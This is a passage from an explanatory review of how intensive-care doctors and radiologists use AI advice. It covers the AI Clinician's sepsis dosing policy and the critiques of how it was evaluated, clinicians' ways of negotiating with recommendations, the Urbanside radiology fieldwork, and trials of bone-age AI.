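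Clinicians dismissed more of these alerts in the evening and at night, even after the researchers accounted for how the patients presented. Alerts do not become less accurate when the shift changes at 3pm, so the extra dismissals probably delayed treatment for some patients. Leaving alerts unassessed after a day with many others probably did too. Dismissals are harder to judge when doctors made them because the patient lacked the usual symptoms. On most wards that would have been a good reason, but these are also the patients in whom doctors are most likely to miss sepsis without help.

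## How do intensive-care doctors treat AI advice on sepsis treatment?

A doctor has to change a dose to follow AI advice on treatment, but only has to look at the patient to respond to a sepsis alert. The doctor may also never learn whether the new dose helped, whereas the record usually shows within days whether sepsis was present.

Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment starves the organs of blood, but too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally gave at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, about two litres for a 70 kg adult, and added vasopressors if blood pressure stayed below a target. The best balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.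 *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that randomised trials found no difference in outcomes between generous and sparing use of fluids.

A patient's recovery or death shows little about whether any one dose was right, because it may come weeks later, after dozens of other decisions, and also depends on the infection and the patient's other illnesses. Some treatments work better than others on average, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) points out that a doctor can't necessarily know which at the time. Doctors therefore have to base their trust in a recommendation mostly on evidence about the tool as a whole.

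### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known tool of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which software works out which series of actions earns the highest total reward. Usually the software experiments as it learns. The AI Clinician had only the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, and the developers built it in five steps:

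1. They divided each record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, using vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Each group is a "state".
2. They defined 25 possible actions, by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. One level of each was "none".
3. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, with nothing in between.
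4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state over the next four hours. They left out moves seen fewer than five times.
5. From these counts, an algorithm calculated the value of every action in every state. The "policy" is the rule that picks the action with the highest value.

The value of action a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

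T is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, R is any reward for reaching that state, and V is the value of continuing from it under the policy. Suppose one dose leads half of patients to a state worth 60 and half to a state worth 20. Its value is 0.99 × 40, or 39.6. If another dose leads 30% of patients to a state worth 80 and 70% to a state worth 10, its value is 30.7, so the policy recommends the first dose.

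Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for what the doctors did. Under the policy, patients would have received less fluid and been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its recommendations.

### A policy nobody has followed

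No doctor had treated patients by this policy, so its value of 84.5 is estimated from patients whom doctors treated in their own way. Researchers make such estimates with importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's. For each block of a patient's stay, they divide the probability that the policy would give the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. If the policy allows only one treatment per state, a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Doctors who chose the recommended treatment half the time would match the policy throughout a 13-block stay for only one patient in 8,192.

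Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed how serious this problem is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained a similar sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom an average of 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those 25 were unrepresentative, typically staying for 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group.

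One version of the calculation ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. It had kept only patients who received neither, and those patients are mostly the least ill. Gottesman and colleagues also plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched, but the curve looked much the same when the "recommended" doses were random or always zero. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, whatever the policy recommends. The low mortality of patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is therefore weak evidence for its advice.

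After Jeter and colleagues raised similar objections to the AI Clinician itself, its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They had restricted the policy to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. They also argued that the policy couldn't be benefiting from the same bias as "never treat", since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They described it as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients before any clinical use.

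The reply addresses "never treat" more convincingly than the shortage of matching patients. In the other 237 states, at most one patient in 20 had received the recommended treatment. The developers kept every patient in the calculation by letting the policy choose other treatments 1% of the time. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 alternatives, the policy is still about 2,400 times less likely to choose any one of them than the recommended treatment. A few unusually well-matched patients can therefore dominate the estimate. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out such estimates because they may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones.

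### Twenty-four clinicians and four patients

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on a newer version of the Boston database and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one US hospital system. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. In video calls, the clinicians thought aloud as they worked through the records of four real patients. For each one, they decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluids and the vasopressor.

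The researchers looked for moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The patients came in random order, but every clinician saw the four versions of the interface in the same order:

- no AI advice;
- a recommendation in words;
- the recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's assignment to a state;
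- the recommendation with a chart that ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had used each.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came in words alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence in their own decision 1.08 points higher. Growing familiarity may explain some of these differences, because the chart always came later. However, they chose the AI's treatment equally often with and without the chart, in 10 of 24 decisions (42%) each, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) when they hadn't seen the advice.

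The chart of measurements showed why the model had put a patient in a particular state, but not why patients in that state should receive a particular drug. It could make the tool look sensible without giving doctors a reason to change their treatment choice. One doctor couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value related to kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. Advice can also raise a doctor's confidence without changing the decision, by confirming a choice the doctor has already made. Imaging experiments can check whether explanations steer readers towards a known diagnosis, but these sepsis cases had no known right answer.

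Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns of behaviour in the recordings. Clinicians in the "Ignore" group made decisions based on their own assessment, although contrary advice made some of them less sure of it. The "Negotiate" group followed parts of the advice. The "Consider" group accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending largely on how uncertain they were. The "Rely" group, called "Trust" in parts of the paper, always followed at least some of the advice.

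| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI advice | Not influenced | Partly followed | Fully followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Seniority did not explain the differences, and both clinicians in the Rely group were senior doctors. One of them followed a treatment with a higher score because they took the score to mean that patients who received that treatment had done better. But the score was the model's estimate, with all the problems that Gottesman and colleagues describe.

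### Negotiation

One senior doctor in the Negotiate group received advice that included a small dose of a vasopressor. The doctor didn't really disagree, but wanted to give fluids first and add the vasopressor if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. A study that recorded only acceptance or rejection would count this as a rejected vasopressor, even though the patient would get the drug two hours later if their blood pressure stayed low.

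Others accepted the advice on one treatment but not the other, or agreed with the general plan and used the amount the AI recommended. They were more willing to follow the AI when the patient seemed stable. The negotiators found the tool the most useful, rating it 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among everyone else.

Counting how often clinicians agreed with the AI overstates its influence in some decisions and understates it in others. Clinicians chose the AI's treatment in about 30 of the 72 decisions made with advice, but the researchers judged that only 12 had fully changed to follow it. Clinicians would probably have made many of the other matching choices anyway. The count also misses most of the AI's influence on the 15 decisions that followed its advice in part.

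Doctors had some good reasons for rejecting the advice. The model's middle fluid dose was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one doctor compared to sprinkling water on the patient. The dose was that small because the developers had divided past doses into equal-sized groups, and in most four-hour blocks patients receive little fluid. Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside that the model didn't have, for instance from raising the patient's legs to see whether the heart responds to extra blood.

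Other reasons are less convincing. Eight clinicians expected the AI to repeat the treatment guidelines, and five judged it by how closely it matched their own habits. Clinicians would learn little from a tool that met either standard.

### Does adapting the advice improve it?

Sivaraman and colleagues could not say whether the negotiated treatments were better, but a larger experiment by some of the same researchers gives a partial answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five sepsis experts who saw no AI advice rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each of six difficult cases. Then 228 US critical-care physicians each treated four to six of these patients. Each physician received no advice on one case and one type of advice on the rest.

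The advice came from a newer model, which finds the 100 most similar past cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On old records, it appeared to do better than doctors overall, but not for patients with many abnormal results. Some physicians saw a single recommendation. Others saw two or three options to consider, or up to three to avoid, which the researchers had hoped would leave more room for independent judgement. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) had similarly proposed ranges of acceptable doses instead of a single dose.

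| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation chose far better plans than the AI recommended. They chose exactly the AI's plan in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which looks like over-reliance. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring plan, such as the same fluids with a different level of vasopressor, and these plans were often top-rated. Several physicians said that advice they disagreed with had made them think again about the patient.

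None of the three types of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). The experiment used only six cases, so the success of neighbouring plans may also partly reflect where the best treatments happened to lie. It still shows that doctors can respond usefully to bad advice in ways other than rejecting it, and that several options can be harder to use than one. Some physicians who saw multiple options complained that the options conflicted.

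When doctors have a simulated patient to examine, they also often change their prescriptions after seeing an AI's suggestion. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, they did so in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Some of the suggestions were deliberately unsafe, so a high rate of change is not necessarily good.

The clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* thought AI was unlikely to change decisions that guidelines or hospital rules already dictate. They thought it would be more useful where experts disagree, and suggested that it could predict whether a patient would respond to more fluid. Such a prediction would have an advantage over a recommended dose because a doctor could check it at the bedside within minutes.

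### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned septic patients to care with or without AI advice on fluids and vasopressors. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study of when to start the vasopressor vasopressin, used the old records of 14,453 patients. CHEST Physician's headline about it, *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, sounds like a report of a trial.

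A trial of AI advice would be a large undertaking. *Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation Targeting Capillary Refill Time in Early Septic Shock* tested a treatment protocol without AI, and needed 86 centres in 19 countries and about three years of recruitment. Doctors' reluctance would be another obstacle. Several of the 24 clinicians whom Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed wanted strong evidence of better outcomes before they would trust such a tool, but a trial can show little benefit if the doctors in it mostly ignore the advice. If they adjust the recommended doses instead, the trial will measure the combined effect of the AI's doses and the doctors' changes, and doctors at another hospital may make different changes.

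## Why did radiologists in one hospital use one AI tool and disregard two others?

A radiologist can usually check an AI result more easily than an intensive-care doctor can check a recommended dose, because the image is still on the screen. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied how radiologists checked AI results in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. For ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists. They recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

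Many of those diagnoses did not involve AI. In *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, Lebovitz (2019) reports that about a third of the roughly 500 diagnoses she had watched by then involved an AI tool.

The chest department had a tool for finding lung nodules on CT scans, the breast department had one for mammograms, and the children's department had one for bone age. All three used neural networks, had published results close to those of radiologists, and gave no reasons for their output. In each department, the radiologists made their own judgment first and then opened the AI result, which usually differed from their own.

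Lebovitz and colleagues call the lack of reasons "opacity of AI-in-use". At first it made radiologists in all three departments less certain. The chest radiologists later used the AI results in their final judgments, while those in the other two departments mostly disregarded them.

### Lung nodules

On a CT scan, a lung nodule and a blood vessel running through the slice both look like small white circles, and one scan can show hundreds of them. Urbanside's chest radiologists scrolled through the lungs in five-millimetre slices, then again in one-millimetre slices, and still worried that they had missed something, for instance behind a rib.

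When a radiologist opened the AI result, the screen jumped to a slice with a circle drawn around the suspected nodule. The tool sometimes left out a nodule that the radiologist had found, but more often it marked places the radiologist had not. The radiologist then checked each mark in several ways:

- zooming in on the spot;
- scrolling through the neighbouring slices, since a white circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule;
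- changing the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density;
- opening older scans to see whether it had changed.

Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices", the ways experts relate an AI result to their own evidence. The checks help the radiologist decide whether to report the spot as a nodule, but they don't reveal how the tool reached its result.

One chest radiologist found three AI marks in places he had not flagged. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two unexpected marks as parts of bones that stuck out into the image. He rejected both and was more confident in his own reading. When the tool failed to load for a third radiologist, she messaged the technician, then phoned, and put the case aside while she waited. She eventually went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote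 the report without the tool.

The chest radiologists were also pleased when neither they nor the tool found any nodules. Their reaction is reasonable only if the radiologists and the tool tend to miss different nodules.

It is unclear how often the tool changed a report. According to the 2022 article, the chest radiologists regularly revised their first opinion. But in 2019 Lebovitz wrote that radiologists in both the chest and breast departments paused over the tool's marks but rarely changed a diagnosis, because they judged most marks to be false alarms. The 2022 article draws on more observation, but neither paper gives a count of the revisions. Both papers describe chest radiologists who valued the tool because it occasionally found something they had overlooked.

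### Breast cancer

Each breast radiologist at Urbanside typically assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. The AI tool marked a suspected mass with a star, suspected calcifications with a triangle, and both together with a plus sign. Calcifications are tiny flecks of calcium that are often harmless but can be an early sign of cancer.

This tool also marked many places that the radiologists had not. They usually glanced at these and moved on. One radiologist said the tool picked up every normal scar and every patch of calcium that had not changed for years. Another could not see why it had marked some patches of calcium but not others that looked identical to her.

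Some of these quick dismissals were well founded. One radiologist ignored a mass the AI had marked because she had already seen it on images from a couple of years earlier. She had compared the old and new images before she opened the AI result, so she learned nothing new from the mark.

A missing mark did not change the radiologists' minds either. They would not cancel a biopsy of a worrying spot just because the tool had left it unmarked. In one case, a woman was called back for more images of a spot the tool had not marked, and a second radiologist judged it benign. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that using the AI result might have avoided some extra tests. But most women called back after screening do not have cancer, so even a poor tool would often look right in such cases.

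Time was a serious constraint. If checking the marks took an extra 30 seconds per patient, it would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 patients. The radiologists had used the tool for years and did not think it found enough to justify the extra time. Some made an exception for very dense breast tissue, in which small calcifications are hard to see. Lebovitz quotes a senior breast radiologist who sometimes skipped the AI result when she was in a rush, while trainees consulted it more consistently.

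The hospital's purchase of the tool is not good evidence that its radiologists wanted it. Lebovitz and colleagues note that breast imaging centres across the US bought such tools after the government required insurers, from 2003, to pay for the use of AI in breast screening. Counting how often radiologists opened the results would also be misleading, because they generally opened them and then disregarded them.

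Lebovitz and colleagues describe the chest department's behaviour as "engaged augmentation". The radiologists compared the AI result with their own judgment and were willing to change their minds, so rejecting a mark after checking it counts as engaged. In "unengaged augmentation", radiologists open the result but accept or ignore it without much thought. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that this is close to automation. That is true of a radiologist who accepts every result, but one who ignores every result works much as they would without the tool, and more slowly.

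The two are also hard to tell apart. The chest radiologist who quickly recognised two marks as bone counts as engaged, but a breast radiologist who quickly recognises a scar does not, even though both looked at what was marked, identified harmless tissue and kept their first answer. The classification depends partly on how willing the observers thought each radiologist was to change that answer.

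### Bone age

Urbanside's pediatric radiologists began using their AI tool in 2018 and had high hopes for it. They saw assessing bone age as simply comparing an X-ray with pictures in an atlas, which they thought a computer should do well. Each radiologist did at most seven or eight of these readings a day, along with 40 to 50 other examinations.

The tool entered a bone age and a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" into the draft report before the radiologist opened the case. The radiologists were supposed to make up their own minds before looking at these results, but the draft opened on a screen beside the X-ray, so some may have noticed the bone age earlier.

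The radiologists' answers roughly matched the tool's in about a third of cases. In one case where they didn't match, a radiologist compared the shapes of the child's finger bones and the gaps between them with the atlas, and decided that the bone age was between 8 and 9 years. The tool's estimate was between 9 and 10, and "closer to 10 actually", she remarked. She checked the same X-ray and atlas again to find out why the estimates differed, but saw nothing that changed her mind.

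Lebovitz gives a slightly fuller account of this case. The radiologist compared the X-ray with the atlas image for age 10 and decided that the child was not that close to it. She added that she sometimes changed her mind after seeing the AI result, but not this time. She had therefore tested the tool's answer, although the 2022 article presents the case as one without interrogation practices. But unlike a chest radiologist, she had no neighbouring slices to scroll through and no particular spot to examine.

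She also couldn't tell which bones had most influenced the result. Urbanside's radiologists gave the most weight to the finger bones because they found the wrist bones more variable. If the tool gave more weight to the wrist, the two answers could differ because of the method, without either being a careless reading. A version of the software could produce a map of the areas that had most influenced the result, but Urbanside had not installed it. (Experiments on explanations test whether such maps help.)

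The radiologists were also puzzled that the tool gave its results in years and months. They usually reported the age of the closest atlas image, or said the child's age was between those of two images. One said she could perhaps divide a year into quarters but not into twelfths. Another knew what a hand looked like at 10 years and at 11, but had no idea what "10 years 1 month" should look like.

A result in months is more precise than one in whole years, but not necessarily more accurate. Some of the disagreement was probably just rounding. If a radiologist and a tool assessed every X-ray identically, but the radiologist rounded to the nearest year, their answers would differ in 11 cases out of 12, assuming every number of months is equally likely. The difference would average three months and never exceed six, so rounding can't explain the gap of about a year in the case above.

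Lebovitz reports that the radiologists changed the tool's bone age estimate in over 68% of cases, by between one month and two and a half years. The percentage is a poor measure of how serious the disagreements were, because a one-month change would rarely matter but a change of two and a half years could affect treatment.

The tool also had some influence on the radiologists. One accepted a result of 14 years 2 months because it was close enough to his own answer of 14. Another had started reporting bone ages in months, and said she had probably been doing so since the tool arrived. So "disregard" is too strong a word for what some of these radiologists did, even though most AI results were changed or discarded.

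### How can a tool agree on "normal" but not on the age?

In published tests, the bone-age tool matched radiologists' verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases. At Urbanside, the bone ages it gave differed from the radiologists' in most cases. Two different ages can lead to the same verdict because the normal range is several years wide. For one 18-year-old, a radiologist chose a bone age of 19 and the tool gave 17 years 4 months, and both counted as normal.

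For example, suppose that 100 children are all exactly 10 years old and that any bone age from 8 to 12 is normal. The radiologist reads each X-ray to the nearest year. The tool's answer is always within 11 months of the radiologist's, and it is too high as often as too low.

| Radiologist's answer | Children | Tool's answer | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 or 11 years | 88 | Always within the normal range | 88 |
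| 8 or 12 years | 8 | Outside the normal range half the time | 4 |
| 7 or 13 years | 4 | Always outside the normal range | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 96 |

The tool agrees with the radiologist's verdict for 96 children. Its bone age estimate could still differ from the radiologist's by more than three months for, say, 67 of them, because most of those differences would not move a child across a limit. Agreement on the verdict would be lower in a clinic where more children were near the limits.

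The 96% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because the radiologist calls 96 of these 100 children normal. A tool that reported "normal" for every child without analysing the X-ray would agree just as often.

The bone-age tool's accuracy score depends heavily on the measure used. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), a companion study of Urbanside's managers, gives the tool's published accuracy as 0.989 for matching experts within 12 months. By that standard, the tool in the example would score 100%, because it is never 12 months off. It would score 96% on the verdict, but only 33% if a match had to be within three months. A radiologist who sees the tool's actual number in each case will notice disagreements that the first two scores don't reflect.

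### Do the suggested reasons fit?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain why only the chest radiologists worked closely with their tool: how much the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time pressure the radiologists face, and how much other evidence their images and equipment provide.

| Department | Effect on uncertainty | Time pressure | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
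| Chest | Reduced it after the radiologist had checked the marks | High | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, older scans |
| Breast | Rarely reduced it | Extreme, with under three minutes a case | Several views, older mammograms, patient history, sometimes ultrasound or MRI |
| Children's | Increased it for a task that had seemed simple | High overall, but only a few bone ages a day | One X-ray and an atlas |

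Time pressure may explain what happened in the breast department, but the chest radiologists were also overloaded and still took the time to check. A lack of other evidence is a good explanation for bone age but not for breast imaging, where radiologists had plenty of other evidence and little time to use it.

The tools' effect on uncertainty fits the result in all three departments, but it partly restates that result. All three tools made radiologists less certain at first. The chest radiologists became more certain because they checked the marks, so their greater certainty cannot fully explain why they started checking.

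The radiologists' choice may have depended more on what they were uncertain about. The chest radiologists worried mainly about missing a nodule, and a tool that points out more places to look helps with that. Once they had found a nodule, they had fairly clear criteria for judging it, such as whether it was larger than five millimetres. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it. Each extra mark could mean another difficult decision, and the tool gave no reasons to help them make it.

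The pediatric radiologists felt fairly sure of their bone-age readings before they had the tool, though those readings may not have been consistent. When the tool's results differed from theirs, some began to wonder whether they knew how to read bone ages at all.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the lung tool was more accurate on Urbanside's patients than the other two. The published scores don't rule this out, and the researchers did not measure the three tools' accuracy in daily use. If nearly all the extra marks on mammograms were false alarms, the breast radiologists were right to give them little attention. The study covered only three departments, which differed in many ways, so it cannot separate these explanations.

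A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought that radiologists would not need explanations if they knew that a tool performed well. Lebovitz and colleagues reject this view, and the bone-age case supports them, since good published scores did not settle the radiologists' doubts. The chest department partly supports the leader's view, because radiologists there came to rely on a tool that gave no explanations. Clinicians who used the sepsis tool TREWS also did not mind not knowing how it worked, and they could examine the patient at the bedside. In both settings, being able to check the result against other evidence seems to have mattered more than understanding the software.

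No one followed the patients long enough to learn whether the radiologists or the tools were right. The nodules that chest radiologists added to their reports may or may not have been harmless, and some of the marks that breast radiologists dismissed may have been early cancers. An observer also couldn't tell whether careful checking led radiologists to correct their own errors or to adopt the tool's. The findings come from a single well-resourced hospital and the versions of the tools it used in 2019, so they are a poor guide to how accurate or useful current tools are.

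### How the managers judged the tools

Urbanside's managers also had to decide whether AI tools were accurate enough to use. In their 2021 study, Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 managers for 11 months as they evaluated five tools. Most of these managers were radiologists who still read images themselves. The researchers observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews. The bone-age tool appears to be the only one in both studies.

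The managers first looked at published accuracy scores, usually the AUROC, and at the qualifications of the experts whose answers the developers had treated as correct. They then tried the five tools on Urbanside's own images, and all of them did worse than expected.

| Tool | Published score | Reference standard | After the trial at Urbanside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 for a match within 12 months | Average of three children's radiologists | Taken further |
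| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines drawn and revised by experts | Taken further |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Taken further |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Undecided |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Undecided |

The article describes the poor results mainly through the managers' reactions, so it is hard to judge how inaccurate the tools were. One manager complained that the brain tool had included half of a patient's scalp in a tumour. Such an error is obvious on the screen, but a disagreement over bone age is much harder to interpret because the managers compared the tool with the average reading of two senior radiologists. If one radiologist says 9 years and the other says 10, the average is 9 years 6 months. A tool that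 gives 10 years 2 months is eight months from the average but only two months from the second radiologist's reading.

The managers did not know how much readings varied between their radiologists, or from day to day for the same radiologist. They also suspected that the developers' experts had learned to read bone age by a different standard.

The mammogram tool's published score was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', but the managers discovered that the developers had not let the radiologists in their study see older images, so that the radiologists and the tool would work from the same information. Urbanside's radiologists considered comparison with older images essential, so the test may have made the tool look better against radiologists than it would in practice.

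Lebovitz and colleagues explain these problems by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". The reference standard records the expert's answer (know-what) but not how the expert compared images, weighed conflicting signs and dealt with doubt (know-how). The distinction explains why the managers lost confidence in the published scores, but a tool can be accurate without working the way an expert does. The doubts about experts' answers are more serious for bone age than for cancer, because bone age has no independent test.

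Oddly, the managers pursued the three tools tested only against experts' opinions and remained undecided about the two whose reference standards included biopsy results. They considered more than accuracy. They thought their existing method of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it, and they saw similar room for improvement in assessing bone age. The chest X-ray tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. But the ultrasound tool required radiologists to draw two boxes around each abnormality, which took extra time for an uncertain benefit.

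In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, a later article for managers, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) advise looking past performance reports and examining the reference standard behind a tool. For a bone-age tool, a hospital could ask who read the test X-rays, which bones they gave the most weight to, and how often they disagreed.

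## Does bone-age AI improve readings, and when do readers override it?

Urbanside's pediatric radiologists changed most of their AI tool's bone-age estimates, but nobody checked whether the changes made them more accurate. Other researchers have compared readers' estimates, with and without AI, to a reference standard set by experts. In nearly every case AI brought readers closer to that standard, although some would have been closer still if they had accepted the tool's estimate unchanged.

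### Six American hospitals

The best evidence from daily practice is a randomised trial that David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues ran at six US centres. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) describes the results. Ninety-three radiologists took part. In 792 examinations the radiologist saw the AI's estimate and could accept or change it, and in another 739 the radiologist worked without it. The reference standard was the average reading of four radiologists who had no AI.

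| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Readings off by more than 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Readings off by more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average improvement was about 18 days of bone age. David Rubin, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought this improvement was unlikely to matter to patients. The drop in large errors is more useful. For every 1,000 examinations, AI prevented about 37 errors of more than a year, including 13 of more than two years.

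Two cases from the group without AI show how seeing the AI's estimate could have helped or harmed a reading. One girl was 6 years 4 months old, and the panel put her bone age at 3 years 5 months. Her radiologist reported 5 years 9 months, which made her very delayed bones look almost normal. The AI's estimate, which the radiologist never saw, was only five months from the panel's. In the other case, the panel put a boy's bone age at about 8 years 4 months. His radiologist was 4.5 months off, but the AI was more than two years too high. If the radiologist had seen the AI's estimate and moved halfway towards it, the error would have grown to 15 months.

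The trial's averages combine both kinds of change, and the balance differed between hospitals. Accuracy improved at five centres and fell at the sixth. According to Ridley, radiologists at the sixth were more likely than those elsewhere to worsen an accurate AI estimate, yet they also outperformed them overall. These findings are compatible, because good readers have less to gain from a tool and more reason to trust their own judgment. Chance may also have contributed, since the six centres averaged only about 130 examinations in each group.

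The trial's registration, Stanford University's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, set no limits on image quality or the child's age, which kept the trial fairly close to ordinary practice. But it departed from ordinary practice by excluding examinations that a trainee had read first, and trainees might be expected to rely on a tool most.

### Six radiologists in Taipei

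In *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (2025), Chang, Chou and colleagues compared two senior radiologists with more than 15 years in radiology, two mid-level radiologists with 6 to 10, and two juniors with less than 3. Each read the same 200 X-rays twice, once with the AI's estimate and once without, in monthly batches of 100. When shown the AI's estimate, the radiologists marked "agree" or "disagree" and entered a bone age. The researchers scored the entered age regardless of which box the radiologist had marked.

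The mean absolute difference from the reference standard fell from 0.74 years without AI to 0.46 years with it. This improvement of more than three months was much larger than in Eng's trial, but these radiologists also started further from their reference standard.

| Reader | Error without AI (years) | Error with AI (years) | Marked "disagree" (of 200) | Improved by a year or more | Worsened by a year or more |
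|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 65 | 39 | 4 |
| Senior 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 65 | 19 | 1 |
| Mid-level 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 23 | 26 | 12 |
| Mid-level 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 55 | 20 | 2 |
| Junior 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 18 | 49 | 1 |
| Junior 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 27 | 48 | 1 |

Chang and colleagues report that 16.8% of readings improved by at least a year and 2.3% worsened by at least a year. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the same person can read the same X-ray differently a month later, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens. But such variation should change readings in both directions, so it can't explain why improvements were so much more common.

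The paper contains several slips. It gives the total number of worsened readings as 28, but the readers' individual counts add up to 21, or 1.8%. The share of readings off by more than a year fell from 24.0% to 8.4% in the results section, but from 33.2% to 14.3% in the discussion. The individual figures average 25.0% and 8.4%, which nearly match the results section, so the discussion's figures are wrong. In a comparison of early and late access to the AI, one radiologist's numbers also appear under another's name. None of these slips undermines the main finding, since all six readers improved.

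### Were the juniors biased?

Chang and colleagues conclude that automation bias was a particular risk for the less experienced radiologists. The junior radiologists marked 45 disagreements in total, compared with 78 for the mid-level radiologists and 130 for the seniors.

Junior 1 was off by an average of 0.79 years without AI, while the AI alone was off by only 0.26, so a reader like Junior 1 should agree with the tool most of the time. Frequent agreement isn't automation bias when the tool is usually right. Of the six readers, Junior 1 disagreed with the AI least and had the smallest error when using it. With AI, the juniors together improved 97 readings by a year or more and worsened two. A mid-level radiologist, the most accurate reader without AI, had the most worsened readings.

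The "agree" box is also a poor measure of how much readers relied on the AI. If Junior 2 had copied the AI's number every time they marked "agree", the 27 readings marked "disagree" would have to be wrong by nearly three years on average to bring their overall average error to 0.60 years. The spread of their errors is too small for that. Junior 2 must often have marked "agree" but entered a different number, perhaps because the AI's estimate seemed close enough. The two seniors disagreed with the AI equally often, but one was far more accurate than the other.

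The Taipei experiment can't show whether the juniors were prone to automation bias, because that would have required many X-rays on which the AI was badly wrong, and it seldom was. The juniors may well have followed bad advice if they had received it. Other researchers tested for automation bias directly by planting wrong AI suggestions in mammograms.

### Should the readers have copied the tool?

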